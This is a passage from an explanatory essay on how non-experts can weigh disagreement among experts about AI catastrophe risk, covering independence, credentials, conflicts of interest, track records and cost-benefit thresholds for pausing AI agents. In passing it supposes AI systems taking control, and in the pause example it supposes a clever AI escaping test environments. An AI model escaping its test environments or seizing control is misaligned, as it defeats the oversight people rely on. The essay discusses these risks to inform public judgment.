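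In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts does not always hold. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow. If many careful people choose X as their authority, their choice is some evidence that X is reliable, even if none of them has studied the subject.

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts serve everyone else better if they don't defer to one another. A doctor giving a second opinion may privately trust the first doctor's diagnosis, but should set it aside and report what the symptoms and tests suggest. Experts can still learn from each other's arguments, as long as they judge those arguments for themselves.

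Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. It compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept a hypothesis. The less autonomous group will agree on it more often. Dellsén assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is true, so the less autonomous group's extra agreement must come when it is false. That group's agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

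Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the result depends entirely on this assumption. The result reverses if the groups are instead equally likely to agree on H when it is *false*. The table shows both cases for invented groups, starting from even odds.

| Group | Agrees on H when true | Agrees on H when false | Chance that H is true if the group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
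| More autonomous | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Less autonomous, on Dellsén's assumption | 50% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Less autonomous, on the reverse assumption | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |

Independence alone therefore doesn't make a group more reliable. Wright thinks autonomy is valuable for another reason, which he calls critical triangulation. Experts with different skills notice different mistakes, so a group that uses all its members' skills is less likely to accept something false. Ten identical experts deciding separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times. On unemployment, three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve would be less useful than a group of one such macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist.

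By this standard, agreement among colleagues at one laboratory counts for less than agreement among the same number of independent experts. Hubinger, Anna Wang and Drake Thomas worked at Anthropic, as Coxon had until that week. They had access to much of the same research, and some may have joined because they were already worried. Their agreement about the danger should probably count for more than one opinion but much less than four independent ones.

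Insiders are better witnesses to what happens at work. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, and Wang said that no viable scientific plan existed for the risks of AI that improves itself. Insiders would know if their own company had such a plan. Several of the other posts mainly confirm that AI researchers are afraid. That is good evidence that Coxon didn't make the fear up, but much weaker evidence that it is justified. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction.

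Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent by 2050, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. A reader should give the three estimates little more weight than one unless the professors reached them separately.

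The sceptics Scripps News interviewed have more varied backgrounds. Khlaaf has worked on software safety, Xing knows microbiology, and Herbert Lin of Stanford sits on the science and security board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This variety gives more weight to their agreement that the case for extinction lacks evidence, though none of them concluded that AI is safe.

### Credentials and endorsements

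Two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning are worried about AI safety and one isn't. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that the holder has mastered the field's methods. AI has no accepted method for predicting whether people could control a superhuman machine, so no award can show that someone is good at predicting this.

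Experts also vouch for each other. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in November Hinton passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training of chatbots with human feedback. Hinton had heard Christiano say that AI might take control within 18 months, and planned to tell a group of government leaders. An official who heard both men might count two warnings about timing, although Hinton was mostly repeating Christiano's and adding his own judgment that Christiano is worth listening to.

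Christiano also has a connection to the companies. In 2016 he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who went on to run Anthropic (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Hinton's estimates show why listeners should ask what an expert's estimate takes into account. In September he called a 10 per cent chance of extinction reasonable, according to Zeteo. But *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says his "independent personal assessment" is above 50 per cent. The lower figure may allow for the opinions of colleagues who disagree with him. If so, a listener who averages it with LeCun's estimate counts LeCun's view twice.

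### Interests on every side

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profits, 38 per cent had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded studies of only the more promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to ask who funded a study.

Almost everyone in the AI dispute has something to gain. The Los Angeles Times reports that some cynics say big AI companies talk about danger to attract rules that would keep out new competitors. LeCun has his own company, AMI Labs, and expects other designs to replace the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Soares wrote a book about extinction and runs an institute that works to prevent it. Researchers who study AI's present harms compete with him for attention and funding. Hinton says the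 heads of some AI companies understand the risks but care only about money. LeCun says many safety researchers have "an agenda to push".

AI company employees also have a reason to keep quiet, because alarm could reduce the value of their shares. Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. As Zeteo pointed out, a person who makes such a promise loses nothing until they have to keep it. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity because he left before his equity vested, according to NDTV. LeCun himself casts doubt on the theory that the warnings are marketing by calling them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

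An example with invented numbers shows how much having something to gain matters. Suppose an expert with nothing to gain would issue a warning 60 per cent of the time if a danger were real and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. The warning would then be 3 to 1 evidence that the danger is real.

| Expert's interest | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | What a warning is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
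| None | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Gains from alarm, so warns half the times they would have kept quiet | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Loses from alarm, so keeps quiet half the times they would have warned | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |

When an expert benefits from raising alarm, their warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it is never evidence of safety. A warning against the expert's own interest counts as much as a disinterested one, though no more in this example. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from people who profit from it. An outsider who suspects everyone equally still can't tell who is right, and should look for arguments that other people can check, as with the Shuttle.

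### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess at first can later become easy for anyone to check. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130, but anybody standing outside that day can see whether it happens.

LeCun's 2023 bet that more controllable systems would replace language models within five years will be easy to check in 2028. The 2026 incidents fit Bengio's 2023 argument about control better than LeCun's. But neither man had said how likely such incidents were by 2026, and it is too easy to credit a forecast that has no date or probability.

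In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. Three years without one would be only weak evidence that the risk had been much lower, just as the Shuttle's early successful flights were only weak evidence that it was safe. Hinton's warning about power cuts and payment systems is easier to test because it concerns a smaller disaster and a nearer date, but he said only that it could happen.

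### When equals disagree

Experts face a version of the outsider's problem when an equally capable expert disagrees with them. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias.

The conciliatory view is that peers who disagree should each move towards the other's opinion. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that if I have no more reason to think you are mistaken than to think I am, I should become neutral. Kelly defends the steadfast view, that somebody who has examined the evidence thoroughly can reasonably keep their belief. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same probabilities, update them by the standard rules and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, which seems to support the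 conciliatory view. Kelly answers that the theorem applies only to people who would reach the same view from the same evidence, and peers might not.

LeCun and Hubinger are probably not peers in Kelly's strict sense, because Hubinger works closer to Anthropic's unreleased systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can still be equally likely to be right if their advantages balance. It also describes someone who considers a friend an equally good judge of global warming, but is 95 per cent sure the friend would be wrong if they denied it. Such confidence can be reasonable when the evidence is overwhelming.

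LeCun seems to take disagreement as proof of poor judgment when he calls Amodei "deluded". This is much harder to justify on a question as open as AI catastrophe than on a settled one. Somebody who does this every time can never learn from a disagreement. An outsider can ask what reason LeCun, or a pessimist who dismisses him, had to doubt the other person's judgment before they disagreed.

An outsider usually has no carefully researched opinion to be steadfast about. But it helps to know whether the experts are steadfast or conciliatory, because conciliatory experts, like the members of the Delphi panel, may already have adjusted their answers to each other's. It therefore helps to ask each expert for two numbers, one that takes colleagues' opinions into account and one that doesn't.

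### Does the dispute show that the field is immature?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that experts in a mature field don't disagree as much as AI experts do about how a machine will behave. They say a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, they were nowhere near building a bomb. They see AI as different because companies can train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work.

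The book concedes that disagreement among experts doesn't prove its thesis, but the disagreement is even weaker evidence than the book suggests. Much of the dispute is about biology, nuclear security and how governments would respond, so it doesn't cleanly measure how well anyone understands AI. Agreement doesn't prove that a field is mature either, since Castle Bravo's designers shared a mistaken assumption about lithium. And if the field is too immature for anybody to be sure that AI is safe, it is hard to see how the book can justify its certainty that everyone will die.

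The argument is stronger against complacency, because any safety argument in an immature field is more likely to contain a mistake. In the formula from the collider debate, this raises the probability that the safety argument is flawed.

### Acting without agreeing on a number

The writer Richard Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with estimates of the chance of extinction from AI that run from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Non-experts can suspend judgment about which estimate is right, but they still have to choose what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suspending judgment about an action amounts to not doing it.

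The previous section weighed the cost of a precaution against the risk it removed. In general, if a precaution costs C and entirely removes a probability *p* of losing L, it is worth taking when the expected loss, *p* × L, is greater than C, or:

*p* > C / L

For example, a company could pause its agents for three months to rebuild its test environments, at a cost of $20 billion. The company fears an attack that would stop payments around the world and cost $2 trillion. The pause is worth its cost if the risk of the attack is above 1 per cent ($20 billion / $2 trillion). An expert who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should oppose the pause, because the expected loss is only $2 billion. Experts who put it at 2 and 17 per cent should both support the pause, without settling their disagreement first. A reader of Hanania's article makes the same point about extinction.

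An outsider judging whether a precaution is worthwhile needs the probability of disaster if nobody takes it. Another of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI, in which case their low estimates are no argument against restricting it. Christiano's two figures show how much an estimate can depend on this assumption. He gave a 15 per cent risk over three years, but later described an AI takeover as roughly a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. If both figures cover the same period, they are consistent with a chance of about 22 per cent that such a race happens and a 5 per cent risk of takeover if it doesn't.

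Most precautions also remove only part of the risk. If a precaution removes a share *r*, the threshold rises to C / (*r* × L), and experts may disagree about *r* as much as about *p*. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of the payments attack at 10 per cent but thinks rebuilding would remove only 5 per cent of that risk, because a clever AI would escape from almost any test environment. The expected benefit is $10 billion, less than the pause costs, so the pessimist should look for a better precaution. A sceptic who puts the risk at 2 per cent but blames bad engineering might expect rebuilding to remove 90 per cent of it. The expected benefit is then $36 billion, more than the pause costs, so the sceptic should support the pause.

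The rule stops being useful if the loss is unlimited, because any probability above zero then justifies any finite sacrifice, even for two precautions that work against each other. Somebody who thinks extinction is infinitely bad can still compare how much each precaution changes the probability of it, but must also count any new dangers the precaution creates. LeCun told TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington State, that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If strict rules left one government or company in permanent control of AI, that could also be an irreversible loss.

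A pause can do harm. If AI would have speeded up medical research, some patients will die waiting for treatments. If a more careless competitor carries on, the pause may remove very little risk or even increase it. But waiting for better evidence before pausing is also risky. Suppose the company will learn in a year whether the pause is needed, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it isn't. If the risk of the attack during that year is 0.5 per cent, waiting costs $18 billion on average: $10 billion in expected losses, plus $8 billion for the 40 per cent chance of having to pay for the $20 billion pause. That is slightly cheaper than pausing now. If the risk during the year is 1 per cent, waiting costs $28 billion on average, and the company should pause at once.
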